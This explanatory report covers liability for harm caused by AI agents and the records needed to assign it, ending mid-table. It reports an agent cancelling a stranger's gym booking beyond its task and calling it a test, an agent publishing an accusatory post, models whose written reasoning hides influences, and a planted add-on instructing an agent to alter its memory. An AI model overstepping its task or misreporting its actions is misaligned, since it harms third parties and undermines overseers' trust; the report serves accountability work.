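# Apportioning responsibility between users and AI systems when an agentic task causes harm

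## The parties, the kinds of harm and the legal terms

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment method. When an agent carries out an instruction and someone loses money, data or reputation, or is injured, the parties who might be responsible usually include the person who gave the instruction and several companies that supplied the technology. An overview in Solicitors Journal found no decided case directly on who is responsible in this situation, and most of the rules that apply are much older than agents.

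### A gym class in Melbourne

In April 2026 Andrew Bird, a Melbourne man who runs an AI document company, gave an agent the job of booking his gym classes. According to Tidy (2026), in *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot in pilates class*, Bird used OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects an AI model to a person's accounts and takes instructions over WhatsApp. The model was Claude Opus 4.6, made by Anthropic. The agent reported that it could book him in well beyond the gym's normal limit. Bird was fourth on the waiting list for another class that week, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It replied that it had removed the customer at the head of the list, as a test, and that Bird was now third, according to the original ABC News report quoted in *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026). Bird asked it to put the customer back, but it could not. He then had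 the agent draft a warning to the booking software's supplier, read the draft and told the agent to send it.

Nearly all of this comes from Bird and his agent's messages, so the word "allegedly" is still needed. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* notes that many readers were sceptical because Bird sells AI products, and he has since deleted his blog post about the episode. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber-security agency, took the story seriously enough to publish advice on it within a day, but ASD (2026) relied on the ABC report for its facts. The harm was smaller than some headlines suggested, since the stranger lost a place on a waiting list, not in the class. None of the press accounts mentions a claim, a charge or any compensation.

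This small case includes all the parties. Bird is the user, the person or business that gives the agent its task. The deployer is the business that offers or runs the agent, often a separate company, such as a bank that gives its customers an assistant. OpenClaw's documentation, which longform.social quotes, describes an assistant "you run on your own devices", so Bird was also the deployer. The developers are Anthropic, which trained the model, and Peter Steinberger, who created the software that turns the model's output into actions. The gym and the supplier of its booking system are the website providers. In other cases, a payment service or an email host would have the same role, as a tool provider. The customer at the head of the list is the third party, meaning anyone who suffers harm without having given the task or supplied the agent.

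Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer, gave ABC News much the same list of people who might be liable. In Security Affairs' *Gym Booking Task Turns Into Real-World AI Cyberattack*, he calls the choice between them an "unknown area of liability in Australia". Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* adds the cloud provider to the list when a business builds its agent on an open model that another company hosts.

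### Where each party could have stepped in

If Bird had asked an ordinary chatbot how to get into a full class, it might have given him bad advice, but that advice could not have harmed anyone unless he decided to act on it.

An agent run has no such pause unless somebody builds one in. The user states a goal. The model breaks the goal into subgoals (find the class, check for a free place, reserve it) and chooses a tool call, a command that the agent software sends to an outside system. The model uses the result to revise the plan and issues the next call. This continues until the agent reaches the goal or stops. Several steps therefore separated Bird's instruction from the cancellation, which he learned of only after the booking system had accepted it.

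The harm could have been prevented at several points in the run, and Bird had the first chance. ASD advises individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks, avoid giving them broad access, and have a human approve their actions, particularly where other people use the same service. The advice to keep to low-risk tasks is weak here because booking a gym class looks about as low-risk as a task can be. Human approval would have worked, because a confirmation gate, a point at which the agent must obtain approval before it acts, would have shown Bird the cancellation while he could still refuse it.

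Steinberger could have built such a gate into OpenClaw for any action that touches another person's booking. He had told Bloomberg News in February that the tool and its security were works in progress, according to The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026). He therefore knew the safeguards were incomplete, as did anyone who read his statement before installing OpenClaw. Anthropic could have trained the model to refuse. Steinberger told Information Age that the latest models from the top laboratories "will usually reject such kinds of behaviour" and that any agent software could have produced the same result. Both remarks shift responsibility away from his own product. If Tidy has identified the model correctly, though, a recent model from a top laboratory did not refuse in this case.

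The supplier of the booking system had the last chance to prevent the harm, but reportedly did not check whether the person cancelling a reservation was the person who held it. That check would have stopped the cancellation whichever model or agent sent it. Andrew Kay of the security company Illumio, also speaking to Information Age, called the user's goal the trigger, the agent's autonomy the accelerant and the missing check the vulnerability. Illumio sells software for containing breaches, so one would expect Kay to favour controls outside the model. The displaced customer could not have prevented the cancellation.

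A party can be able to prevent a harm without being at fault for it. Economists of law ask the narrower question of who could have avoided the harm at the lowest cost. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, thinks this is generally the developer, who controls training, design and safeguards, but argues that users should bear more responsibility as they become better able to understand the risk they are taking. Herbosch's example is a doctor who relies on a diagnostic tool despite knowing its error rate. In the gym case, the booking supplier could probably have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. The supplier is neither user nor developer, so an analysis that considered only "the human" and "the AI company" would have missed it.

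### Who suffers, and which claims follow

The victim's identity matters first because it affects whether a contract covers the loss. A user who loses files or money through an agent usually has an agreement with whoever supplied it, and its terms greatly affect who bears the loss. A third party has no such agreement with the user or the developer and must rely on tort, the law of civil wrongs, which does not require a contract. Harm to the public may be too widely spread for any one person to sue over, so the authorities act instead. Their fines punish and deter but do not in themselves compensate victims. More than a dozen US state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Axios reports.

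Five legal terms recur from here on.

- Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused a foreseeable loss. One American test, named after the judge Learned Hand, treats a missing precaution as careless when its cost *B* is lower than the probability of the harm *P* times the size of the loss *L*, or *B* < *P* × *L*.
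- Strict liability does not depend on proof of carelessness. In *Rylands v Fletcher*, a nineteenth-century English case, the judges applied it to people who bring something dangerous onto their land and let it escape. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that US courts are unlikely to extend it to AI makers under current law, at least if judges see AI as socially useful.
- Vicarious liability makes one person answer for another's wrong because of the relationship between them, typically an employer for an employee.
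- Product liability falls on makers and sellers for harm caused by a defective product. Whether software counts as a product varies by country, and EU states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt rules under which it does.
- Pure economic loss is financial loss that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property. English and American courts mostly refuse to award it in negligence, with exceptions, for instance where the defendant took on responsibility for the claimant's finances.

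The type of harm then largely settles which of these claims a victim can bring.

| Harm | Example | Likely claims | Usual obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | An agent orders the wrong dose of a medicine | Negligence, product liability | Proving carelessness or a defect |
| Property | An agent running a house's heating lets the pipes freeze | Negligence, product liability | Product rules often leave out business property |
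| Data | An agent deletes files or emails a client list to a stranger | Contract, data protection law | Courts may not count lost data as property |
| Money | An agent pays a false invoice or makes a bad trade | Contract | The rule on pure economic loss |
| Reputation | An agent publishes an accusation | Defamation | Identifying the publisher; separating fact from opinion |

The case in the last row has already happened. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent published a post attacking Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the programming library matplotlib, and accused him of prejudice. The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his weblog that it was unclear whether the agent's owner was even paying attention. Shambaugh could have difficulty bringing a defamation claim, because he would need to find a person to sue and a court might well read an accusation of prejudice as opinion.

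The fullest guide to these claims in England and Wales is a legal statement published in July 2026 by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that promotes the use of English law for new technology. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) summarises its conclusion that contract, negligence, product liability, misrepresentation and defamation can handle most cases without a special AI regime. The statement does not bind courts. Its drafters, Lavy, Munden and colleagues, confined it to harm that nobody inflicted deliberately (*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*). Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, notes that it omits data protection and intellectual property, so someone whose personal records an agent has leaked would need other guidance.

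The displaced gym customer does not fit the table well. The customer was not injured, no property was damaged, and any financial loss was tiny. OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), an incident database entry with AI-generated text, describes the harm as a denial of fair access. That description is reasonable, but people cannot ordinarily sue in negligence for such a harm, however alarming the agent's conduct. The customer's best complaint is probably to the gym, under the membership contract.

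### Why the agent cannot pay

Only a legal person, such as a human being or a company, can owe a duty, own property or face a lawsuit. Delaney told ABC News that an AI agent is not a legal person under Australian law, and the Taskforce says the same of English law. Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, starts from the same position in *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) and asks "where does the loss fall?" if an agent departs from its instructions despite safeguards.

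Judges have so far looked for a person behind a program's actions. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), which Solicitors Journal discusses, programs had traded at about 250 times the market price with no human involved in the individual trades. To decide whether one side had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake, the majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal examined what the programmer knew when he wrote the program. That approach works for software that follows fixed rules, but less well for an agent whose developer never wrote down, and perhaps never imagined, the step that caused the harm.

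AI agents' lack of legal status also rules out ordinary vicarious liability, which makes an employer liable for an employee's wrong. An AI agent cannot commit a wrong in the legal sense, so under English law nobody is vicariously liable for the agent itself. An employer may still be liable for an employee who uses an AI agent carelessly at work.

Legislatures could grant AI agents legal personality, as they have done for companies. Some scholars have proposed this, but Herbosch thinks existing rules, with adjustments, are adequate for today's agents. The practical objection seems stronger than any philosophical one. Unlike a company, an agent has no assets, so a judgment against it would be worth nothing unless someone else had first put up money or bought insurance. An investigator who concludes that "the agent was 60% responsible" has therefore described part of what caused the harm but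 has not settled who bears the loss. The user, the deployer, a developer or a website provider must still bear that 60%, or it stays with the victim.

### Cause, blame and payment

"Who is responsible?" combines three questions, and much of the argument over agents comes from people answering different ones. The first is what caused the harm, which is a matter of fact. In the gym case, the agent's cancellation and the lack of a check in the booking system both caused it. The second is who deserves blame, a moral question that depends on what people knew, intended and could control. Bird said he never meant to cancel anyone's place, and perhaps nobody here deserves much blame, a situation that philosophers discuss as a responsibility gap. The third is who should pay, which is a legal and practical question. The gym could give the displaced customer a free class even if nobody did anything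 wrong.

The party to blame is not always the one who must pay compensation. Under strict liability, even a careful manufacturer pays, while a reckless user whose agent happens to do no damage owes nothing. Accountability to a regulator is a separate matter. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority holds bank boards accountable for all AI-driven decisions, but Solicitors Journal cautions that this does not determine who is liable in court. Ian Jeffery, chief executive of the Law Society of England and Wales, asked in *Clearer guidance needed on AI harms* for it to be easier to prove "what caused AI harm and who should pay for it". He did not mention blame, and many victims are right to put causation and compensation first.

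An investigator would normally establish cause first, by tracing the user's instruction, finding the step that did the damage and checking whether it fell within the user's scope of authority, the set of actions the user had permitted. Nobody can judge whether the user was careless without knowing the instruction and the harmful step. Blame comes next, then legal liability, then the division of the loss and its collection. A strict liability claim skips blame, and the law professor Anat Lior told Axios that courts need not always look inside the system, since a judge may infer fault simply from a self-driving car running a red light. Most agent cases will lack such plain evidence, so the investigator will need a record of the run and should secure it before anything else. In Bird's case the public has a few messages quoted in the press and a blog post that its author has taken down.

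## What records an agent must keep

An action record is a stored, time-stamped account of the instructions, tool calls, approvals and results in one run of an agent. Bird's messages with his agent are only a small part of this record, since they leave out the command sent to the booking system and the system's response. An outsider can't tell from the messages whether the booking system had rejected an earlier attempt, or whether Bird's settings allowed cancellations.

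Most agent software keeps logs, mainly to help programmers find bugs, but these logs are often patchy. In *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, Yu (2026) argues that current frameworks apply logging inconsistently and proposes an audit trail that links every action to the request that triggered it. A log field is worth keeping for assigning responsibility if two parties could plausibly disagree about it after a loss.

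### Nine fields and a mistaken payment

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a plumber's invoice for £480 and the agent pays £4,800. The table shows an example entry for that payment and the dispute each field would settle.

| Field | Sample entry | Dispute it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Exact instruction | "Pay the plumber's invoice that came today", typed by the account holder at 14:02:10 | Did the user ask for this? |
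| System prompt (the deployer's standing instructions to the model) | Version 41, full text attached; includes "retry failed payments" | Did the deployer's instructions lead to the step? |
| Model and software version | Model name and release; agent software 3.8.2; bank plug-in 1.4 | Whose product was running, and has it changed since? |
| Permissions in force | Known payees only; limit £5,000; approval needed above £100 | Did somebody give the agent too much power? |
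| Data read and its source | Invoice 2231, total £480.00, attached to an email that arrived at 09:15 | Was the document wrong, or did the agent misuse it? |
| Tool call and result | Bank transfer to Hartley Plumbing, amount 4800.00, sent 14:06:31; bank accepted 14:06:32 | What did the agent send, and did the bank carry it out correctly? |
| Retries and blocked attempts | 14:06:05, amount 480.0; bank rejected the format | Was this a first attempt, or a way round a refusal? |
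| Approval, with what the approver saw | Account holder pressed "approve" at 14:05:40; screen showed "Hartley Plumbing, £480.00" | Did the user agree to this payment? |
| Hand-offs to other agents | None | Which agent made the mistake, and who runs it? |

With all nine fields recorded, the dispute should be quick to settle. The user asked for the right thing and approved the right amount, the invoice was correct, and the agent changed the figure when it reformatted it after a rejection. The software was also at fault, because it let an approval for £480 cover a payment of £4,800. Without a record of the approval screen, the deployer could simply point out that the user had pressed "approve".

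An approval record is of little use if it contains only "approved: yes". *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025), a governance framework by three IBM employees, specifies how a human reviewer sees the proposed action, the reasons for it and its likely effects. It also logs whether the reviewer approved, changed or refused the action.

Some other fields are easy to record badly. Long-running agents often summarise earlier conversation to save space, so the record needs the user's original words, not the summary. Web pages change, so the record also needs a copy of what the agent read or a way to verify a copy. The permissions field should include any delegation credential, which is a digitally signed statement that a named user allows a named agent to do stated things within stated limits.

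Yu's audit trail makes an entry before each action, another after it and another if it fails. If the software crashes just after a payment goes out, the entry made beforehand may be the only record of it. Yu also wants the parameters of each tool call recorded, but the paper's short code sample stores only the time, the session, the function name and the stage. If someone copied that sample into a payment agent, the log would show that a transfer had happened but not how much it was for.

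When one agent hands work to another, the record needs more than the next agent's name, because one agent's wrong output can become another's input. *PROV-AGENT* (2025), from a team that includes Oak Ridge National Laboratory, addresses this problem by extending an existing web standard for provenance (the traceable origin of an instruction, a piece of data or an action) so that prompts, responses and decisions link to what happened downstream. The team built it for scientific workflows and tried it across small local devices, cloud services and supercomputers. It would be harder to use across a chain of purchasing agents at different companies, because those companies have less reason to share data.

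A version number also doesn't show who decided to deploy that version. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, 2026) proposes recording this in a ledger that links training, testing and deployment to the approvals and waivers people gave. The ledger would help a claimant who says that a company released a model despite a failed test. But it covers the life of the model, so it would not include the £4,800 payment.

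### The model's own explanation

Yu would also record the agent's chain of reasoning. This takes little effort, but the reasoning deserves less weight than any of the nine fields. A model generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text, and the explanation may not match the process that selected the action.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, then checked the reasoning in cases where the hint had evidently changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. These percentages may not carry over to current agents, because both models are old and an exam question is not much like a payment.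 Written reasoning may also be more reliable on long tasks, where a model needs to write out the steps to make progress. But some developers release only a generated summary of the reasoning, so an investigator can't check the original text.

An explanation that a model gives afterwards is even weaker evidence. Bird's agent described its removal of the other customer as a test, but we can't tell from that description whether the run involved any kind of test. Khan and colleagues list "false legibility" among the risks of a medical agent. In their example, an oversimplified reason for rejecting a treatment misleads both doctor and patient. Stated reasoning is best used as a lead. For example, if the model wrote that an invoice was for £4,800, the investigator should check the invoice itself.

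### When a record is good enough

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) try to define what a record must contain to support a defensible verdict. In their terms, accountability means that somebody can decide whether the agent broke a rule and who was responsible. Auditability means that the system leaves enough trustworthy evidence to decide this, and auditing is the work of deciding it. Their main claim is that accountability requires auditability.

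They write the verdict as *V* = (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*), where *s* is the action, *c* its context, *ν* whether the action complied with a rule, *r* who or what was responsible, and *σ* the protection against tampering. They derive one dimension of auditability from each element.

Action recoverability, the dimension for *s*, has two measures. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record. Fidelity is the average share of necessary details that the record keeps for those it includes. If a payment needs four details (payee, amount, account and time) and the record keeps only the time, coverage is 100% and fidelity is 25%.

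Lifecycle coverage (*c*) concerns the phases of a run, such as retries, approvals and fallbacks. Nian and colleagues imagine an agent that tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, rewrites the message and gets human approval on the second attempt. An auditor who sees only the final email cannot tell whether it was an ordinary message or one rewritten to evade the check. They measure both the share of phases on record and the size of the gaps, since a log that captures 90% of phases might be missing one step or a thousand. They acknowledge that a missing approval phase could mean either that nobody approved the action or that nobody logged the approval, a difference that matters a good deal for liability. Explicit markers at the start and end of each phase might resolve this, but Nian and colleagues leave the question open.

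Policy checkability, for *ν*, is whether someone can apply a rule mechanically using the record. The result can be "comply", "violate" or ⊥, which means the record is insufficient to decide. Responsibility attribution, for *r*, is the share of actions that an auditor can trace from the tool that acted back to the person who started the run. A log may show that agent B called an outside service but not that agent A gave B the job. The other dimensions depend on the last one, evidence integrity, because even a complete record is of little use if someone could have rewritten it.

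The paper's one formal proposition is about ⊥. Let *F* be the set of fields a rule *π* needs, and let *S* be the steps in the run that could supply them. If some field in *F* is missing from the record of every step in *S*, then *π* is undecidable on those records, because the auditor needs every field in *F* to appear in at least one of them.

Nian and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a deep result. It also assumes that checking a rule always requires every field the rule mentions, which is not always true. If payments must be both under £5,000 and approved, a payment of £6,000 breaks the rule whether or not anybody logged an approval. The result is still useful in practice. For example, a deployer that never stores what the approval screen showed cannot check whether the amount paid equals the amount the user approved for any payment, no matter how many payments it has on file or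 what else it logs.

An agent is auditable under this definition when seven of these measures reach minimum values, which are set separately for each deployment. The definition includes no guidance on choosing those values, so two experts could apply it to the same agent and disagree. The method also covers only rules that a machine can check. This excludes rules like "Do not reveal anything that could identify the customer," and many of the rules that people sue over are of that kind.

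### Detecting an altered entry

Nian and colleagues grade a log's protection against tampering on four levels. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At level 1, the log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries, but they aren't cryptographically linked. Level 2 adds a hash chain, and level 3 adds digital signatures, which outsiders can check without trusting the system that produced the log. Only two of the approaches they surveyed had any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection.

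A hash function turns a text of any length into a short, fixed-length value, and a good one makes it practically impossible to find a second text with the same value. In a hash chain, each entry's hash is computed from the entry and the previous hash: *h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *entry*ᵢ). Real systems use functions such as SHA-256. A toy version that shows the linking multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the amount in the new entry, and takes the remainder after dividing by 97. Here it is for the plumber's invoice, reduced to three entries and starting from a hash of 0.

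| Entry | Amount | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent reads invoice | 480 | 7 × 0 + 480 = 480 | 92 |
| 2. User approves the amount on screen | 480 | 7 × 92 + 480 = 1,124 | 57 |
| 3. Agent sends payment | 4,800 | 7 × 57 + 4,800 = 5,199 | 58 |

Suppose the deployer changes the amount in entry 2 to £4,800 to make it look as if the user approved that sum. The calculation becomes 7 × 92 + 4,800 = 5,444, which leaves a remainder of 12. The stored hash is 57, so a checker spots the change. If the deployer also replaces the 57 with 12, entry 3 no longer matches its stored hash of 58, because 7 × 12 + 4,800 = 4,884, which leaves a remainder of 34.

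The deployer can replace that hash too, making the whole chain consistent again. Someone outside must therefore hold the original final hash, 58, or the entries must be signed with a key that the deployer does not control. Signing with the deployer's own key would stop an outside hacker but not the deployer. A bare chain also can't reveal that entries have been cut from the end, since entries 1 and 2 still check after entry 3 is gone. An outside copy of the latest hash would reveal the missing entry.

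These protections don't help if an entry was false or incomplete when it was written. And as Nian and colleagues point out, a company that signs its log after an incident proves only that nobody has changed the log since it was signed.

### How far agents are from this standard

*Auditable Agents* backs its position with three studies. To show that the gap is real, one study ran Agent Audit, the team's own program for finding security flaws in source code, on six open-source projects: OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct. The program reported 617 problems and rated 269 of them critical. In 64% of cases, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it. The paper argues that software that fails basic security checks is unlikely to produce trustworthy records.

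They call this a lower bound, which seems doubtful because only 134 of the 617 findings were in the program's highest confidence tier. When they ran a later version on OpenClaw, it produced 680 findings and automatically classed 615 as likely false alarms, mostly because OpenClaw trusts its extensions by design. The six projects may have had a lower rate of false alarms, but nobody counted missing log fields, which are what the argument is about. The OpenClaw scan also found an add-on that contained instructions for the agent to edit a memory file that shapes its behaviour in later sessions, so the "data read" field should include the agent's own memory.

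The second study addresses the objection that keeping good records would slow agents down. It tests Aegis, which was also built by the researchers who evaluated it. Aegis sits between the model and its tools. It inspects each call, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a human, and writes a signed, hash-chained entry. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls took no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond, so no user would notice the delay, although any wait for human approval would add to it. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a test set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The researchers' own group assembled the attacks, so the perfect score is not very informative. The delay figure doesn't depend on the choice of attacks and is the strongest evidence in the paper. Aegis records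 which agent made each call but not the full chain of agents and people behind it, which leaves a gap in attribution.

The third study examines what can be recovered when the logs are gone. Its method, implicit execution tracing, slightly biases each agent's choice of words according to a secret key, so that someone with the key can later work out which agent wrote which part of a text. With four to six agents working together, it assigned between 82% and 87% of the text correctly (counted in tokens, the word fragments that models produce). When the researchers removed all agent identities, agent-level attribution fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%. Rival methods reached at most 4.2%, but even the higher figure is much too low to hold anyone responsible for a loss. The method also has to be installed beforehand, recovers the authorship of text but not the arguments of a payment, and has not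 been tested against someone trying to defeat it.

Nian and colleagues acknowledge the main weaknesses. All three tools are their own, all the software is open source, and they have not taken any deployed agent from a real violation to a finished verdict. Commercial agents may have better internal logs than the studies suggest. Together, the studies give good evidence that keeping proper records is technically practical, but much weaker evidence of how many agents lack them.

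### Who should hold the record

The agent software around the model should write the log entries as calls pass through it, as Aegis does. The model should not write the log, because it retains nothing between runs unless that software stores it, and a log it writes about itself has all the problems of the model's explanations.

The deployer sees more of the run than anyone else and will usually have to keep the main copy of the records. It is also a likely defendant. If a person runs an agent on their own machine, as Bird did, that person gives the instructions, holds the evidence and can delete it.

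Tool providers' records offer a partial check on the deployer's. A bank has its own record of the transfer, and the supplier of Bird's booking system presumably has one of the cancellation. Neither would contain the user's instruction or the approval screen, but if the bank's log shows £4,800 and the deployer's shows £480, the discrepancy needs explaining. Nian and colleagues expect that often no single party will hold the complete record, and they list as an open problem how several parties could combine their partial records without sharing them in full.

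An independent custodian of full records would be the most trustworthy keeper, but also the most expensive and intrusive. An outside body that holds only hashes of the records would provide most of the benefit. The deployer keeps the records themselves and sends the latest hash every few minutes, after which it cannot alter the entries that hash covers without detection. OpenAI has also suggested giving users a ledger of their agent's actions, which would give a readable copy to someone with an interest in keeping it. For ordinary consumer agents, it seems reasonable to combine the deployer's log, the user's copy and the outside hashes. When several agents work together, the business that runs the layer coordinating them is best placed to keep their records consistent.

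### The EU's logging duties and the time allowed for claims

The main statutory logging rules are in the EU's AI Act, and they cover only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include AI used for hiring or credit scoring (Annex III) and AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I). An agent that pays invoices or books gym classes would not normally qualify. Under *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor its operation. The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, which must record, for instance, the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results.

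Two other articles cover retention. Article 19, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers (roughly, the developers in this report's terms) to keep logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 puts a similar duty on deployers, according to the European Commission's summary, *Article 26*. The Act defines a deployer as anyone who uses a system professionally, which includes many business users but not people who use AI for personal purposes, so Bird would have had no duty to keep logs.

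None of these duties applies yet. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, it postponed all high-risk obligations, including all three articles, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published one standard, on quality management, with the rest still in development.

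Companies do not yet have an official specification of what a good log contains. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual contents (inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, versions and errors) will not be enough to comply, because many serious failures come from confusion about who had delegated what and whether anyone exercised real oversight. Article 12 is vague enough to support that reading, but a company could also defend a less detailed log under it.

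Six months is short beside the time that people have to sue.

| Claim | Usual time limit |
|---|---|
| Breach of contract, England | 6 years from the breach |
| Negligence (property or financial loss), England | 6 years from the damage |
| Personal injury, England | 3 years from the injury or from learning of it |
| Defamation, England | 1 year from publication |
| Defective product, new EU rules | 3 years from learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable; normally no more than 10 years after the product went on the market |
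| Personal injury, California and New York | 2 years and 3 years |
| Written contract, California and New York | 4 years and 6 years |

Suppose that in January 2028 a hiring agent emails a list of applicants to a stranger, and the employer finds out in October. The deployer could have deleted the log in July, arguing that six months suited the system's purpose, even though the time limit for an English contract claim would have had more than five years left. English and American courts expect parties to preserve evidence once they anticipate a claim, but here nobody anticipated one until after the log was deleted. Six months is a minimum, and a careful deployer would keep records of payments, deletions, outgoing messages and approvals for at least as long as the relevant claims can be brought.

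### Privacy, cost and the incentive to keep little

Privacy is the best argument for keeping less. An agent that sorts someone's email reads messages from hundreds of people who never agreed to appear in its log, and EU data protection law requires organisations to hold no more personal data than they need. That law takes precedence over Article 19. Nian and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and mention redaction, encryption and restricted access, but do not establish which of these would leave a record good enough for an audit.

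Hashes can partly resolve the conflict between keeping evidence and erasing personal data. If a deployer builds the chain from the hash of each document and stores the documents separately, it can later erase a person's email without breaking the chain. Anybody can check a surviving copy, such as the sender's, against the hash to confirm that it is the email the agent read, but if no copy survives, the evidence is lost. I expect most deployers to need different retention periods for different fields, such as years for the amount and payee of a transfer and perhaps weeks for unrelated emails that the agent read during the task.

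Storage cost is a weaker argument against keeping full records. A business with 1,000 agent runs a day, 200 steps per run and 20 kilobytes of text per step would produce 4 gigabytes a day, or just under 9 terabytes over six years. At $20 per terabyte per month, storing all six years would cost less than $200 a month. Adding a half-megabyte screenshot to every step would multiply the total by about 26, which is a reason to save screenshots only for approvals and other important steps. Security is probably the larger expense, because a store of everything an agent has read and done is an attractive target.

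A deployer may have a reason to keep few records, because detailed ones could be used as evidence against it, and without them it can say that nobody knows what happened. Customers cannot tell how good a deployer's records are until something goes wrong. Good records sometimes protect the deployer, for example by showing that a user approved the exact payment now in dispute, but this is unlikely to persuade a company that expects to be at fault more often than not. The incentive to keep records therefore depends heavily on how courts treat missing logs.

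Before they sign, buyers can also ask a supplier to fill in the "Auditability Card" that Nian and colleagues propose. It has six questions, one for each dimension and one about what happens when logs are missing. Nian and colleagues filled in a partial card for Aegis, and they answered the last question by saying that Aegis has no built-in recovery and depends on outside evidence.

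## Establishing who gave the agent its instructions

The sample record of the plumber's payment includes an instruction "typed by the account holder at 14:02:10". The software detected only that somebody typed it while that account was open. A teenager at the family computer or a thief with the password would have produced the same entry.

Before holding the user to an instruction, an investigator needs to establish four facts:

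- which person or firm holds the account
- which copy of the agent acted
- what the account holder had allowed that agent to do
- whether the instruction really came from the account holder

If a thief gets into a user's account and instructs the user's agent to do something within its permissions, the instruction is the only part of the evidence that looks wrong.

The account holder is usually the easiest to identify, because the deployer took some details at sign-up. Identifying which copy of the agent acted is harder. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) explains that two agents from the same release share a version tag and a hash of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), so neither value identifies a single agent. In *AI Identity* (2026), Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung separate the trained model, the configured agent with its system prompt and tools, the running process, and the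 authority a person has delegated to it. One configured agent may run as thousands of processes at once. According to figures the paper cites, only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are passwords for software. If ten agents share a key and one of them sends money, the bank's log cannot show which one did.

### Issuing, checking and cancelling a delegation credential

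*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) presents the most developed proposal for linking these facts. It would let a website verify that its visitor is an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person has permitted the action. The design extends OAuth 2.0, the protocol that lets a calendar app read a traveller's itinerary from an airline, and OpenID Connect, which handles logins through a provider such as Google.

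Suppose a user wants an agent to pay household bills of up to £500 each until 31 March.

1. The user logs in to an identity provider, which issues a signed token with information about the user.
2. The user registers the agent with that provider. The agent gets its own token, containing a unique identifier and perhaps a description of its abilities. A vendor could do this automatically whenever a customer creates an agent.
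3. The user signs a delegation token. It refers to the other two tokens and states the £500 limit, the expiry date and an address where a bank can check whether the user has cancelled it.
4. The agent presents the tokens to the bank with its payment request.
5. The bank checks the signatures, the expiry date, the cancellation address and the limit, and then accepts or refuses the payment.
6. If the user cancels the delegation, the bank refuses further requests once it learns of the cancellation.

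With this credential, the bank would have refused the £4,800 payment to the plumber, whatever had gone wrong inside the agent. An instruction in the agent's prompt to stay below £500 offers much weaker protection because the bank never sees it.

A cancellation takes effect only when the bank checks for it. If the bank checks the cancellation address before every payment, the agent loses its access at once. If it checks once an hour, the agent could keep making payments for most of an hour, so an investigator needs to know when the user cancelled and when the bank found out. Cancelling does not recover money that has already left the account.

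South and colleagues recommend writing limits as machine-readable rules about resources such as accounts, folders and websites. Ordinary software can enforce those rules even if someone has tricked the model. A model could translate a user's plain English into such rules for the user to approve, but they acknowledge that people may miss translation errors. They also acknowledge that the identity provider could compromise a person's privacy by tracking their agents across every service the agents visit. The paper describes a design but doesn't test it, so it provides no evidence of how often users would set sensible limits.

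The larger limitation is that the credential shows the user allowed payments of up to £500 for household bills, but not that the user asked for this one to be paid, so a false bill for £450 could pass every check.

### Agent identifiers and technical standards

A website can use an identifier to tell which agent it is dealing with, whether or not the agent has permission to do anything. Alan Chan, a researcher in AI governance, has developed the idea with colleagues in several papers. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes unique identifiers that would link an action to an agent and to its user, developer and deployer. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that an identifier could connect sub-agents to the agent that created them, and could let a service stop one harmful agent without blocking the rest. An internet address is a poor substitute because it may not reliably identify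 one agent. However, attackers could use identifiers to target particular agents and their users.

Existing standards supply parts of this system. In April 2026 Otsuka and colleagues reviewed the main ones and found that none covered the whole life of an agent's identity. The table draws on their review, except for the row on signed web-bot requests.

| Standard or draft | What it offers | What it lacks |
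|---|---|---|
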